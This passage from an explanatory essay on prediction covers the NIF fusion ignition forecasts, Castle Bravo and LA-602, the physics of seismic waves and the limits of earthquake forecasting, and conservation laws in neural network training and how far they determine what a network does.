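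Official forecasts became more pessimistic. According to the American Institute of Physics, a 2016 government review found that the codes were "not capturing the necessary physics" to predict ignition with confidence. Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start* quotes the review's conclusion that ignition was unlikely within two years and uncertain within five. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (July 2022) says that people originally expected ignition with a laser energy of about 1 MJ, but that estimates had since risen to roughly 5 to 10 MJ.

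On 5 December 2022, 2.05 MJ of laser energy produced 3.15 MJ of fusion energy. The early estimate of the energy needed was too low, and the later ones were too high.

### The forecast before the shot

A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs the facility, had forecast the December result in late November. They started from an August 2021 experiment that released 1.35 MJ and several attempts to repeat it, which showed that the yield was extremely sensitive to small variations.

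Kustowski and colleagues describe the method. The team trained a neural network on about 30,000 simulations to imitate the simulation code quickly. For each experiment, they inferred which flaws, such as an uneven implosion or contaminated fuel, would explain the measurements. The differences between the repeated experiments showed how much these flaws vary from shot to shot. For the new design, they ran only a few dozen more simulations, adjusted the network to match them, and fed it the same distribution of flaws.

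Like Oliver and colleagues, they put the variation in the physical model and used the model to calculate its effect in a new case. A curve fitted to the measured yields would have applied only to the old design.

Sources disagree about the probability of ignition that the team predicted. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives 50.2% for the new design and 17.3% for the 2021 one. Kustowski and colleagues give 48% and 7%. Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*, the summary of a talk, gives around 50% for the new design. But Spears, Brandon and colleagues (2025) give over 70% in *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, and Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports their figure as 74%. The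 published accounts do not explain the difference. The figure of about 50% has better support as a record of what the team believed beforehand, because three earlier accounts agree on it.

A single success cannot show which figure was better, because someone who forecast 74% gave the outcome only about 1.5 times the probability that someone who forecast 50% did. Kelli Humbird, a member of the team, said in the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory article that one good prediction doesn't validate a model. Kustowski and colleagues report that later experiments with the same laser energy also matched the predictions, though this is the team's assessment of its own work. Los Alamos National Laboratory noted in 2025 that Livermore had repeated ignition several times.

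The 2022 forecast was also a much shorter extrapolation than the original. The new design used 8% more laser energy than the experiments the team had calibrated on. Livermore's previous large laser, Nova, had delivered 120 kilojoules, so the designers of the first campaign extrapolated by a factor of about 15 in energy.

The 2012 shortfall supports Hopkins and Sharp's concern about surprises, because experienced people with excellent measurements had missed effects that together changed the result by a factor of about 50. It does not show that the weapons stockpile assessments are wrong, since weapons codes could draw on more than 1,000 full tests, while the fusion designers had never seen a capsule ignite.

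### When the model leaves out a process

A model can pass every check and still lack an important process, if that process affects the quantity of interest but has little effect on the available measurements.

Something similar happened with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was about 15. They had assumed that one of the two natural forms of lithium in the fuel would be practically inert, but it reacted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose crew developed radiation sickness.

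Varying the parameters of the reactions in the model could not have exposed the missing reaction. The first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, had used a different fuel, so its results could not have tested the assumption about lithium either. The third step of the procedure might still have helped, because the prediction depended on a specific claim about lithium that physicists could have tested in a laboratory.

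Eight years before Castle Bravo, the Los Alamos report LA-602 (1946) dealt with an unknown reaction more cautiously. In it, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere by setting off a chain of fusion reactions in its nitrogen. They had no good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other at such temperatures, so they assumed a rate much higher than they thought realistic and compared the energy gained with the energy lost.

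The burning could spread only if hot air gained energy faster than it lost it. The main loss is radiation from electrons passing close to nuclei, which physicists could calculate from well-established theory. Fusion requires two nuclei to meet, and the radiation requires an electron to meet a nucleus, so both rates are proportional to the square of the air's density. Density therefore cancels out of their ratio, which depends only on temperature.

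Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6, at a little over 100 billion kelvin. They argued that the bombs then under consideration could not heat enough air to that temperature, and that if much larger bombs did, a further kind of energy loss would dominate.

An error in the reaction rate was unlikely to overturn this conclusion, because LA-602 already assumed a rate that favoured ignition. At Bikini, by contrast, the assumption about lithium erred in the dangerous direction. The argument in LA-602 still depended on a complete list of the important processes. The report acknowledged that a more complicated form of burning might be possible, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

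The planners of Castle Bravo could have used a similar bound. Conservation of energy limits a bomb's yield to the energy it would release if everything in it that could react did so. That limit would have been too high to predict the yield, but they could have used it to decide how large an area to evacuate.

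## Why seismic waves are predictable and earthquakes mostly are not

Once an earthquake has started, seismologists can calculate to within a second or two when its waves will reach another continent. But they can't say in advance when a particular fault will produce a large earthquake. Momentum conservation and the elasticity of rock apply in both cases, so the difference in predictability must come from something else the predictions depend on.

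### From momentum to waves

Take a thin slice of rock with density ρ, and let u be its displacement from rest. If the stress σ on one face of the slice differs from the stress on the other, the difference changes the slice's momentum. Momentum conservation therefore gives

ρ ∂²u/∂t² = ∂σ/∂x.

This holds for any material, but it has two unknowns, u and σ. The missing constitutive relation is Hooke's law, the same rule as for the steel in the bridge, and the strain here is ∂u/∂x. With a stiffness M, σ = M ∂u/∂x, and so

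∂²u/∂t² = (M/ρ) ∂²u/∂x².

Any shape that travels without changing, u = f(x − ct), satisfies this wave equation if c = √(M/ρ).

In three dimensions, Hooke's law can have up to 21 constants, but symmetry leaves only two for rock with the same elastic properties in every direction. They are its resistance to compression, K, and to shear, G. A wave's speed is √(M/ρ), where ρ is the rock's density and M is its stiffness, which is K + 4G/3 for waves that squeeze the rock and G for waves that shear it. In granite with K = 50 GPa, G = 30 GPa and a density of 2,700 kg per cubic metre, the squeezing waves travel at 5.8 km/s and the shearing waves at 3.3 km/s.

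The strain in a seismic wave is the speed of the moving ground divided by the speed of the wave. Far from an earthquake, ground moving at 0.1 millimetres per second strains the rock by only about 2 parts in 100 million. In laboratory tests, rock follows Hooke's law closely up to strains of about one part in a million, so the distant wave stays well within the range where the law holds, even if the earthquake was enormous.

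Nobody has sampled rock from a depth of 2,000 km, but waves from past earthquakes have crossed it many times. Seismologists used the arrival times of these waves to work out the wave speed at each depth, and standard Earth models such as IASP91 and ak135 list the results. A compressional wave takes about ten minutes to reach a station 6,700 km away, and it usually arrives within a second or two of the time these models predict. The prediction is partly interpolation, because each new earthquake sends waves through rock that earlier waves have crossed.

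Small errors in a model's wave speeds also have little effect on predicted travel times when they vary randomly along the path. Suppose the path consists of 65 stretches that each take about 9 seconds, and the model's speed in each is randomly 1% too high or too low. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about 0.75 seconds. If they all had the same sign, the total would be about 6 seconds.

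### Where wave predictions get worse

A wave's length is its speed divided by its frequency. In granite, a shear wave that oscillates once a second is 3.3 km long, and one that oscillates ten times a second is 330 metres long. Waves scatter from structures about as large as themselves, and nobody has mapped most of the crust in 300-metre detail. Seismologists can therefore often calculate the shape of low-frequency waves, but they usually predict only the average strength of high-frequency ones.

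Soft soil causes a different problem. If little of the wave reflects as it passes from rock into soil, energy conservation keeps ρcv² constant, where v is the speed of the ground. In soil with a density of 1,800 kg per cubic metre and a wave speed of 200 m/s, the ground moves five times as fast as in the granite. A ground speed of 0.1 m/s in the rock becomes 0.5 m/s in the soil, which produces a strain of 0.25%. Soil softens and absorbs energy at such strains, so Hooke's law no longer holds.

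In 1985 an earthquake more than 300 km away devastated parts of Mexico City that stand on an old lake bed. In places, the clay is about 40 metres thick and carries shear waves at about 80 m/s. Such a layer resonates with a period of four times its thickness divided by the wave speed, which is 2 seconds here, and many mid-rise buildings sway with a similar period. An engineer can predict this resonance from measurements of the layer, but not from an Earth model that lists only the average wave speed at each depth.

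### How a fault fails

Suppose the land on one side of a locked fault moves past the land on the other side at 35 mm a year, roughly the rate on California's San Andreas Fault. If this motion bends a zone 100 km wide, Hooke's law implies that the shear stress rises by about 0.01 megapascals (MPa) a year. A large earthquake typically releases a few megapascals, which take a few hundred years to build up again. If a seismologist's estimate of how much more stress the fault can bear is off by 1 MPa, the predicted date of the next earthquake is therefore off by about a century.

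Nobody can measure the stress and strength across a whole fault at the depths where large earthquakes start. Scientists drilled 3.2 km deep through the San Andreas Fault near Parkfield, but the large earthquakes there start several kilometres further down.

Friction determines when the fault slips. Laboratory experiments led to the rate-and-state law,

τ = σₙ [μ₀ + a ln(V/V₀) + b ln(V₀θ/D)],  dθ/dt = 1 − Vθ/D,

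where τ is the frictional stress, σₙ the stress pressing the surfaces together and V the slip speed. μ₀ is the friction coefficient at a reference speed V₀. The state θ is roughly the age of the contacts between the surfaces, and D is how far they must slip to replace those contacts. If a is 0.010 and b is 0.015, a tenfold increase in speed first raises the friction coefficient by 0.023. As fresh contacts replace the old ones, it falls by 0.035, so fast slip ends up meeting less resistance than slow slip.

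The slip runs away only if the slipping patch is longer than roughly

L = GD / (σₙ(b − a)),

because the rock around a smaller patch is stiff enough to restrain it. In the laboratory, D is often about a hundredth of a millimetre. With σₙ = 100 MPa, this makes L about 60 centimetres. Some estimates for natural faults put D at a centimetre or more, which would make L 600 metres or more. The law is the same in both cases, but one starting patch might be detectable from the surface and the other would not.

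Once a rupture starts, it continues if it releases enough energy at its edge to break the next part of the fault. Suppose it has an even chance of stopping each time its area doubles. About one rupture in 1,000 then gets through ten doublings, which multiply its area by about 1,000 and, because magnitude is logarithmic, raise its magnitude by three units. For every 1,000 earthquakes of at least magnitude 4, there would be about one of at least magnitude 7. Real earthquakes follow nearly the same pattern, the Gutenberg–Richter law, in which the number of earthquakes above magnitude M is proportional to 10^(−bM), with b (unrelated to the friction constant) close to 1. A seismologist can predict these proportions without knowing which small rupture will grow.

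### The Parkfield forecast

Parkfield had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In 1985 scientists forecast, with about 95% confidence, that another would occur by 1993. They set up a dense network of instruments to record it, but it did not occur until 28 September 2004.

The forecast was right about the place and size but missed the date by 11 years. Its date range was also narrower than the record justified. The five intervals average 22 years, with a standard deviation of 7. If they are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard 95% range for the next earthquake runs from almost immediately after the 1966 one to about 2010. The forecasters got a much narrower range largely by treating the early 1934 earthquake as an exception.

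### Are earthquakes inherently unpredictable?

Geller, Jackson and colleagues argued in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997) that individual earthquakes are probably inherently unpredictable. They cited the view that Earth's crust is in a state of self-organized criticality, in which slow loading keeps a system close to the point where a small disturbance can grow to any size. Whether a small earthquake grows would then depend on countless fine details throughout a large volume of rock. According to *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (2015), the physicist Per Bak argued similarly in a 1999 debate that the state before a large event is essentially identical to the state before a small one.

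Their evidence for criticality was the size distribution, which has no typical size except near the largest magnitudes. This evidence is inconclusive because the same distribution could arise if the stress on each fault determined the size of each earthquake in advance. *Positive Feedback, Memory and the Predictability of Earthquakes* also points out that a critical state results from long-range correlations between events, and *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* notes that long correlations in time can make large events easier to predict.

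Geller and colleagues had stronger practical evidence. A group of prediction researchers invited nominations for the best earthquake precursors and received 31, but none fully met the group's criteria. Researchers usually identified the supposed precursors only after the earthquake, and these varied from one earthquake to the next. *Are Earthquakes Predictable?* (Kagan, 1997) likewise concluded that random noise could explain the reported cases.

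In *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, the seismologist Max Wyss objected to giving up on prediction and argued that at least some earthquakes may be predictable to some extent. He compared Geller and colleagues to the experts who thought Columbus could not reach India by sailing west. Past failures do not prove Wyss wrong, but they give no reason to expect a warning system soon. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026) describes how the debate then moved from whether earthquakes are predictable to how predictable they are.

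### The GPS precursor

Laboratory faults slip slowly before they break. In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet looked for the same behaviour before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, using GPS positions recorded every five minutes. They calculated how each station should move if slip began where the earthquake later started, compared this with the recorded movement, and added up the results from 3,026 records. The total rose during the two hours before the earthquakes. A similar rise appeared in only 0.03% of 100,000 samples from random times.

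Owen (2023) reports in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* that Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard soon reanalysed the data. GPS stations in a region share some errors, and the rise disappeared when Bradley and Hubbard subtracted the movement the stations had in common.

Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, confirmed this but replied that the subtraction might also remove real slip. When they added artificial slip to earlier GPS noise, the subtraction removed the slip too, but with other samples of noise it usually made the slip clearer. They also found that the rise was largest when they assumed the correct location and slip direction, and shared errors have no obvious reason to match these. But when they randomly reassigned the expected movements among the stations, 6.5% of the trials gave a rise at least as strong,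 so the evidence is much weaker than the 0.03% suggests.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, show that a data-processing error can look like a precursor at the correct location. They examined 24 stations near the magnitude-7.8 earthquake that struck Turkey and Syria in February 2023. They found an apparent acceleration before the earthquake that was strongest at its true starting point, was larger than any before 192 imaginary earthquakes at other times, and remained after they subtracted the shared errors. But they had processed each day's data separately, which left a jump at midnight, and the earthquake struck at 01:17 Universal Time. When they processed the days continuously, the signal disappeared. This error does not explain the whole 2023 result, because most earthquakes do not strike so close to midnight.

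In *Did Short‐Term Preseismic Crustal Deformation Precede the 2011 Great Tohoku‐Oki Earthquake?*, Hirose, Kato and Kimura examined the magnitude-9 earthquake using tiltmeters, which do not rely on satellites. They found no accelerating deformation in the two hours before it. Any slow slip must have been smaller than the equivalent of about magnitude 6.4. Bletery and Nocquet's average signal corresponds to magnitude 6.3, so the tiltmeters could have missed slip of that size.

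Even real slow slip might not provide a useful warning, because faults often slip slowly without a large earthquake following. *Precursory moment release scales with earthquake magnitude* (2019) links larger earthquakes to more slow slip beforehand, but assumes that all the recorded slow slip helped to start the earthquake. One of its cases is the earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, on 6 April 2009. Slow slip there began on 12 February and lasted almost two weeks, ending more than five weeks before the earthquake.

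### What forecasts achieve

Forecasters can do better with rates than with individual earthquakes. The standard tool is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, in which every earthquake can trigger others. Its expected rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ),

where μ is the background rate and the sum covers all past earthquakes. The number of aftershocks κ grows exponentially with magnitude m, and g decreases with time as (1 + t/c)^(−p), with p usually near 1. The model draws each new magnitude at random from the Gutenberg–Richter distribution, whatever happened before, so it forecasts when earthquakes are more likely but not which will be large.

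Zhuang and Sornette measure predictability by how much information such a forecast adds over a constant-rate forecast. Suppose a region averages one earthquake a month, but half of them occur in aftershock sequences that take up 5% of the time. The rate is then 10 a month during the sequences and 0.53 otherwise. The average gain per earthquake is ½ ln 10 + ½ ln 0.53, or about 0.83, so the forecast gives the observed earthquakes a geometric average of 2.3 times the probability that a constant rate would. But an earthquake that starts a new sequence occurs between sequences, when the forecast rate is about half the average.

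Fair tests need data that the forecasters have not seen. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes prospective tests, which use forecasts issued before the earthquakes, from pseudo-prospective tests, which withhold the later part of an existing record. The usual checks, described in *The EEPAS Model Revisited* (2025), compare the forecast with the number, locations and magnitudes of the earthquakes. In a five-year prospective test in California that began in 2006, one of the most successful forecasts was made mainly by smoothing the locations of past small earthquakes. ETAS has also performed consistently well in prospective tests, according to *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024).

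Stockman and colleagues compared ETAS with five neural networks on Californian earthquakes from 1971 to 2021, and none of the networks forecast better than ETAS. In principle, the networks were flexible enough to correct some of its known faults, such as ignoring how an earthquake can relax stress and make others less likely. Earlier claims that such networks did better had relied on a Japanese benchmark that left out the Tohoku earthquake and mixed training and test periods, so a network could learn from aftershocks of the earthquakes it was supposed to forecast.

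Other researchers look for signs of high stress. A low b-value means a larger share of earthquakes are big, and many seismologists associate it with high stress. *Advance identification of where the 2026 Kumamoto earthquake would begin* (2026) reports b-values of 0.6 to 0.8 around the starting point of a magnitude-7.1 earthquake in Japan, from 2019 until just before it struck. With b = 0.7, about 1 in 126 earthquakes above magnitude 4 would exceed magnitude 7, compared with 1 in 1,000 for b = 1. The low values lasted for years, so they give little information about when an earthquake will happen. To judge whether low values help predict location, researchers also need to count the places that had them but no large earthquake afterward.

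### What remains predictable

| Quantity | Typical prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Long-run rate on a locked fault | At 35 mm a year and 5 m of slip per earthquake, one about every 140 years on average |
| Sizes across a region | About a tenth as many earthquakes for each extra unit of magnitude |
| Aftershock decay | About a tenth as many on day 10 as on day 1 |
| Shaking at a given distance from a given rupture | Usually within a factor of about two |

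The long-run rate of earthquakes depends on a balance much like a conservation law. Over thousands of years, the slip in earthquakes plus any slow creep must add up to the motion of the plates. This limits the average rate but not the date of any one earthquake. The number of aftershocks is less certain than how their rate decays. *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (Li, Zhang and Sornette, 2025) estimates that, in part of China, this number grows with magnitude with an exponent of 0.83 ± 0.19, so a magnitude-7 earthquake triggers between four and ten times as many aftershocks as a magnitude-6 one.

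Engineers can often design a building without knowing when the next earthquake will happen. If earthquakes on the fault in the table occur at random, the chance of at least one in the next 50 years is about 30%. That probability and the expected shaking are enough to decide how strong the building should be. But an official deciding whether to evacuate a city tomorrow needs to know when the earthquake will happen, which seismologists cannot predict.

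### Signs that a quantity will be hard to predict

Some warning signs are visible before anyone attempts a prediction.

1. Small changes in unmeasured inputs produce a different kind of outcome. A modeller can test for this by varying the stress on a simulated fault within its uncertainty. If the rupture stops after 1 km in some runs and continues for 100 km in others, a better solver will not help. This is a severe form of the sensitivity to untested parts of a model that Oliver and colleagues check for.
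2. The errors do not average out. A travel time adds up small delays along the whole path, but one strong patch can stop a rupture.
3. Each event changes the conditions that produced it. Waves leave the deep rock almost unchanged, so old measurements still apply to the next wave. An earthquake rearranges the stress on its fault, so even a perfect map of the stress beforehand would soon be out of date.
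4. Past outcomes span a huge range with no typical size. This does not prove that individual outcomes are unpredictable, but it makes an average a poor guide to the next one.
5. More detailed models fail to beat simple rates on data that their developers have not seen, while explanations of individual events keep appearing afterwards.

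## Looking for conserved quantities in neural network training

People who want to predict what a trained neural network will do have no laws like the ones engineers trust. The climate networks that conserved energy exactly did so only because their designers built the atmosphere's balances into them. But neural networks have many symmetries of their own, and in physics Noether's theorem links symmetries to conserved quantities, so researchers have looked for similar quantities in training and found many. These quantities can influence how a network learns, but researchers can predict very little about what the finished network will do from their values alone.

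### A conservation law for one neuron

Researchers call most of a neural network's parameters weights. One of the smallest possible networks has two of them:

f(x) = w₂ ReLU(w₁x),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If w₁ is positive, the output is w₁w₂x for positive x and zero for negative x. The network's behaviour then depends only on the slope p = w₁w₂.

Training changes the weights to reduce the loss L, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. In gradient descent, each step moves the weights a short way down the slope of the loss. Gradient flow idealizes these steps as continuous motion, with dw/dt = −∂L/∂w for every weight w.

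The loss depends on the two weights only through p. If g stands for dL/dp, the chain rule gives

dw₁/dt = −g w₂ and dw₂/dt = −g w₁.

The squares w₁² and w₂² therefore both change at the rate −2g w₁w₂, and their difference,

Q = w₁² − w₂²,

stays constant. The derivation works for any training data and any smooth loss, much as energy conservation holds for any potential that does not change with time.

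There is a symmetry here too, since doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the function unchanged. But *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) points out that Noether's theorem does not apply directly. This is because gradient flow, like the block sliding to a halt, does not come from an action.

Three choices of weights show how little Q reveals about the function:

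| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Q | Output for positive x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 4x |
| (4, 1) | 15 | 4x |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 9x |

The first two networks compute the same function but have different values of Q, while the first and third have the same Q and compute different functions. Q is therefore a behaviourally silent invariant, meaning that training keeps it fixed but its value does not determine what the trained network does.

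Q helps to predict the final weights. Suppose the slope that best fits the data is 6. Gradient flow from (4, 1) keeps Q at 15 and ends at about (4.14, 1.45), while gradient flow from (2, 2) ends at about (2.45, 2.45). Nguyen and Montúfar derive the general formula for an equivalent network without the ReLU. Both final pairs of weights compute 6x, however, and we can predict that from the data without knowing Q.

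### How ordinary training breaks the law

Real training takes steps of a finite size η. One step changes w₁ to w₁ − ηg w₂ and w₂ to w₂ − ηg w₁. In the new value of Q, the terms proportional to η cancel, which leaves

Q_new = (1 − η²g²) Q.

Suppose the weights are (4, 1), the loss is ½(p − 6)² and η is 0.05. Then g is −2, and one step moves the weights to (4.1, 1.4). The slope rises from 4 to 5.74, while Q falls only from 15 to 14.85. Later steps barely change Q, because g is close to zero once the network fits the data.

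Developers often add weight decay, which also pulls each weight towards zero at a rate λ times its size. The equation for w₁ becomes dw₁/dt = −g w₂ − λw₁, with a similar change for w₂. The terms in g cancel again, and

dQ/dt = −2λQ.

Q therefore shrinks exponentially, as e^(−2λt). If training lasts long enough, Q ends up near zero whatever its starting value.

Larger steps can change Q much more. Training often reaches the edge of stability, where the largest curvature of the loss is about 2/η and the weights oscillate across a valley. The derivative g does not settle to zero during these oscillations, so each step shrinks Q further. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies this in a network whose output is the product of two weights, with a target of 1. In three runs, the difference between the squared weights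 moved towards zero, then stopped changing at the largest value for which the solution was stable. By the paper's formula, this value is 0.97 for a step size of 0.9. In a ReLU network with three hidden neurons, however, some of the corresponding quantities rose and others fell, so finite steps do not always push a network towards balance.

Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, disrupts conservation laws more. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024) prove in *Keep the Momentum* that any laws that remain under momentum depend explicitly on time. Linear networks usually have fewer laws with momentum than without it, and ReLU networks have none. This matters for large language models because developers usually train them with Adam, which includes momentum.

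Researchers can sometimes calculate how these quantities change when they are not conserved. In *Neural Mechanics* (2020), Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues modelled the effects of weight decay, momentum, finite steps and the randomness of training on small batches of data. For the image classifier VGG-16, they could describe how 12,751 distinct combinations of weights change over time. The network has more than 14 million weights, so these combinations cover only a small part of its training.

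Two groups have measured the drift in larger networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples at each step. In *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested image and language models. The drift grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the step size, in line with an earlier theoretical bound. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the bound.

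Nguyen and Montúfar trained a six-layer language model on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps, without momentum or weight decay. They compared each conserved difference with the corresponding sum, which is not conserved. Many of the differences drifted less than the sums, but in some blocks of two layers this was true only for the first 5,000 steps. The conservation laws can therefore hold approximately during training, but they can become less accurate as training continues.

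### Symmetries without conservation laws

In 2023, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré set out a general test for which quantities stay constant under gradient flow for every possible training set. A smooth quantity is conserved if its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is at right angles to every push that a training example can give the weights. They also showed that the number of independent conservation laws equals the number of weights minus the number of independent directions in which training can move them, including directions that no single example pushes in but that a sequence of different pushes can reach.

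Nguyen and Montúfar use the same idea to relate laws to symmetries. If h is a conserved quantity, moving the weights along its gradient leaves the loss unchanged, so every independent law comes with an independent symmetry. For Q, this is the symmetry that scales one weight up and the other down. The reverse does not hold, and their example is a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs,

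f(x) = UVᵀx,

where U and V are two-by-two matrices of weights and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. Only the product UVᵀ affects the output.

The network has eight weights, but the product has only four entries, so at typical weights the training examples can move the weights in four independent directions. Moving them in the other four directions leaves the function unchanged, which gives four symmetries. One stretches the first hidden unit's outgoing weights and shrinks its incoming ones, another does the same for the second unit, and a third stretches and shrinks mixtures of the two. The fourth rotates the two hidden units into each other.

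The three stretches each have a conservation law. If u₁ and u₂ are the columns of U, and v₁ and v₂ those of V, the conserved quantities are

|u₁|² − |v₁|², |u₂|² − |v₂|² and u₁·u₂ − v₁·v₂.

The rotation does not add a fourth law. A full turn returns the weights to their starting values, so a quantity whose gradient pointed along the rotation would have to rise throughout the turn and still end at its original value, which is impossible. (Xie, Howard and Mazzola used a similar closed-loop test to find the inconsistency in the hydrogen table.) Counting directions also gives three laws, since a sequence of pushes can reach a fifth direction, leaving three of the eight.

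This gap limits even predictions about weights. If the function that fits the data is αx, the starting values of the three conserved quantities determine how strongly the final U and V stretch their inputs. They leave one rotation undetermined, and the network computes αx whatever that rotation is.

### Laws in modern networks

Whether a network has conservation laws depends on its design. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron has its own conserved quantity, the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming ones. Many newer networks replace ReLU with a smooth curve called GELU. This removes the rescaling symmetry, because doubling GELU's input does not double its output (GELU(2) is 1.95, while twice GELU(1) is 1.68). Tran and colleagues prove that layers with GELU have no conservation laws, apart from constants that do not depend on the weights.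 SwiGLU, a layer common in recent language models, multiplies two signals together, one of which depends linearly on its weights. SwiGLU layers do have a conservation law, because scaling those weights up and the outgoing weights down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged.

Attention layers, which let a language model relate the words of a text to each other, also have conservation laws. They compare words using two weight matrices, one for "queries" and one for "keys", and in the basic design only the product of the two matrices affects the result. As in the two-by-two example, this gives a set of laws for each attention head, the unit that makes one such comparison. A head of width 128 has 8,256 laws. Many recent models rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on a word's position, which leaves only 64 laws according to Tran and colleagues' result. Nguyen and Montúfar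 argue that the proof for basic attention has a gap, and they give their own proof, which also covers a variant in which several sets of queries share the same keys.

*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) shows that adding a skip connection, which passes a block's input straight to its output, does not change the block's conservation laws. A law that holds for one part of a network often holds for the whole network too. But Tran and colleagues' method does not extend easily to stacked layers or to layer normalization, which rescales signals inside most language models, so there is still no complete list of conservation laws for a whole language model.

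Symmetry in the training data can create further conservation laws when the loss is squared error. For example, suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the training set, including its answers, is unchanged by a quarter turn of the (x₁, x₂) plane. Gradient flow then shrinks both weights in the same proportion, so w₁/w₂ stays constant. This ratio affects behaviour because it sets how strongly the network responds to one input relative to the other. However, the law no longer holds if the network is trained on lopsided data. For common classification losses such as the logistic loss, Galley, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026) prove in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* that data symmetry generally creates no further laws if the symmetry group is finite.

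### Bushnaq's case against these quantities

In a forum post, *PSA*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that these conserved quantities are mostly boring. In physics, the values of conserved quantities often distinguish systems that behave very differently, such as a ball of gas with a lot of energy and angular momentum and one with little of either. In a neural network, the symmetry connects sets of weights that produce the same behavior, and the conserved quantity only labels where the weights lie among these sets. He thinks this may be useful for bookkeeping in calculations about learning, but doubts that it offers much insight into what happens inside a network.

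Nguyen and Montúfar's result extends this argument beyond Bushnaq's one-neuron example. If gradient flow conserves a smooth quantity h for every training set, then moving the weights slightly up or down h's gradient changes h but leaves the loss unchanged for every training set. For most common losses, the network's function is then unchanged too. Fixing h therefore does not rule out any function that the network could otherwise compute with nearby weights. By contrast, changing the energy of the gas in the cylinder at a fixed volume changes its temperature and pressure.

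The rotation in the two-by-two network is a continuous symmetry that supplies no conserved quantity, although Bushnaq writes as if every continuous symmetry supplied one. This doesn't weaken his conclusion, since it means there are fewer conserved quantities than he supposed.

Replies to the post mention symmetries that exist only for some values of the weights. For example, if a ReLU neuron outputs zero for every input, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the network's output. Bushnaq expects the corresponding conserved quantities to be just as uninformative. He is clearly right in this case, because the weights that stay constant are ones the network does not use.

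### When the starting value matters

A better reply is that two networks can compute the same function before training and different functions afterwards, because their conserved quantities differ. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, worked this out exactly for a linear network with one hidden neuron. With two inputs, its output is

f = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂),

and if all the weights learn at the same rate, the conserved quantity is δ = a² − w₁² − w₂². When δ is large and positive, the incoming weights w₁ and w₂ learn fastest. When it is large and negative, the outgoing weight a does.

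Suppose the training set contains a single example, the input (1, 0) with the right answer 1. The data then say nothing about how the network should respond to x₂. Three networks all start out computing 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, and gradient flow trains each until it fits the example:

| Starting a | Starting w₁ and w₂ | δ | Final output for (1, 0) | Final output for (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
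| 1 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.376 | 0.266 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −1.99 | 1 | 0.79 |

Training on the example never changes w₂, but it changes a, which multiplies w₂. In the last network, a has to grow almost eightfold to fit the example, and the response to x₂ grows with it. The three networks started with the same function and fitted the same data perfectly, but they would give very different outputs for the input (0, 1).

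Kunin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When many solutions fit the data, δ sets the balance between choosing the one with the smallest overall weights and preserving the network's starting direction. The starting value can therefore matter. But δ alone does not determine the outcome, because reversing the sign of w₂ at the start leaves δ unchanged and turns the last network's 0.79 into −0.79.

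In experiments with larger networks, they also trained a wide ReLU network on examples labelled by a narrow one. The wide network's neurons lined up closely with the narrow network's when it started with small outputs and positive δ, but did not line up at all when δ was negative. In a sweep of starting values with 100 inputs, small outputs and large positive δ gave the lowest test error. The neurons quickly changed which inputs they responded to, although the weights moved only a little.

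Further experiments suggest that starts of this kind make the early layers of image networks easier to interpret and reduce the number of examples needed to learn tasks with a hierarchical structure. These starts also shorten the delay before a network learning modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock) begins to solve unseen problems correctly. Linear networks, by contrast, learn new features quickly only from balanced starts. Developers therefore need to test a rule about δ before applying it to another kind of network.

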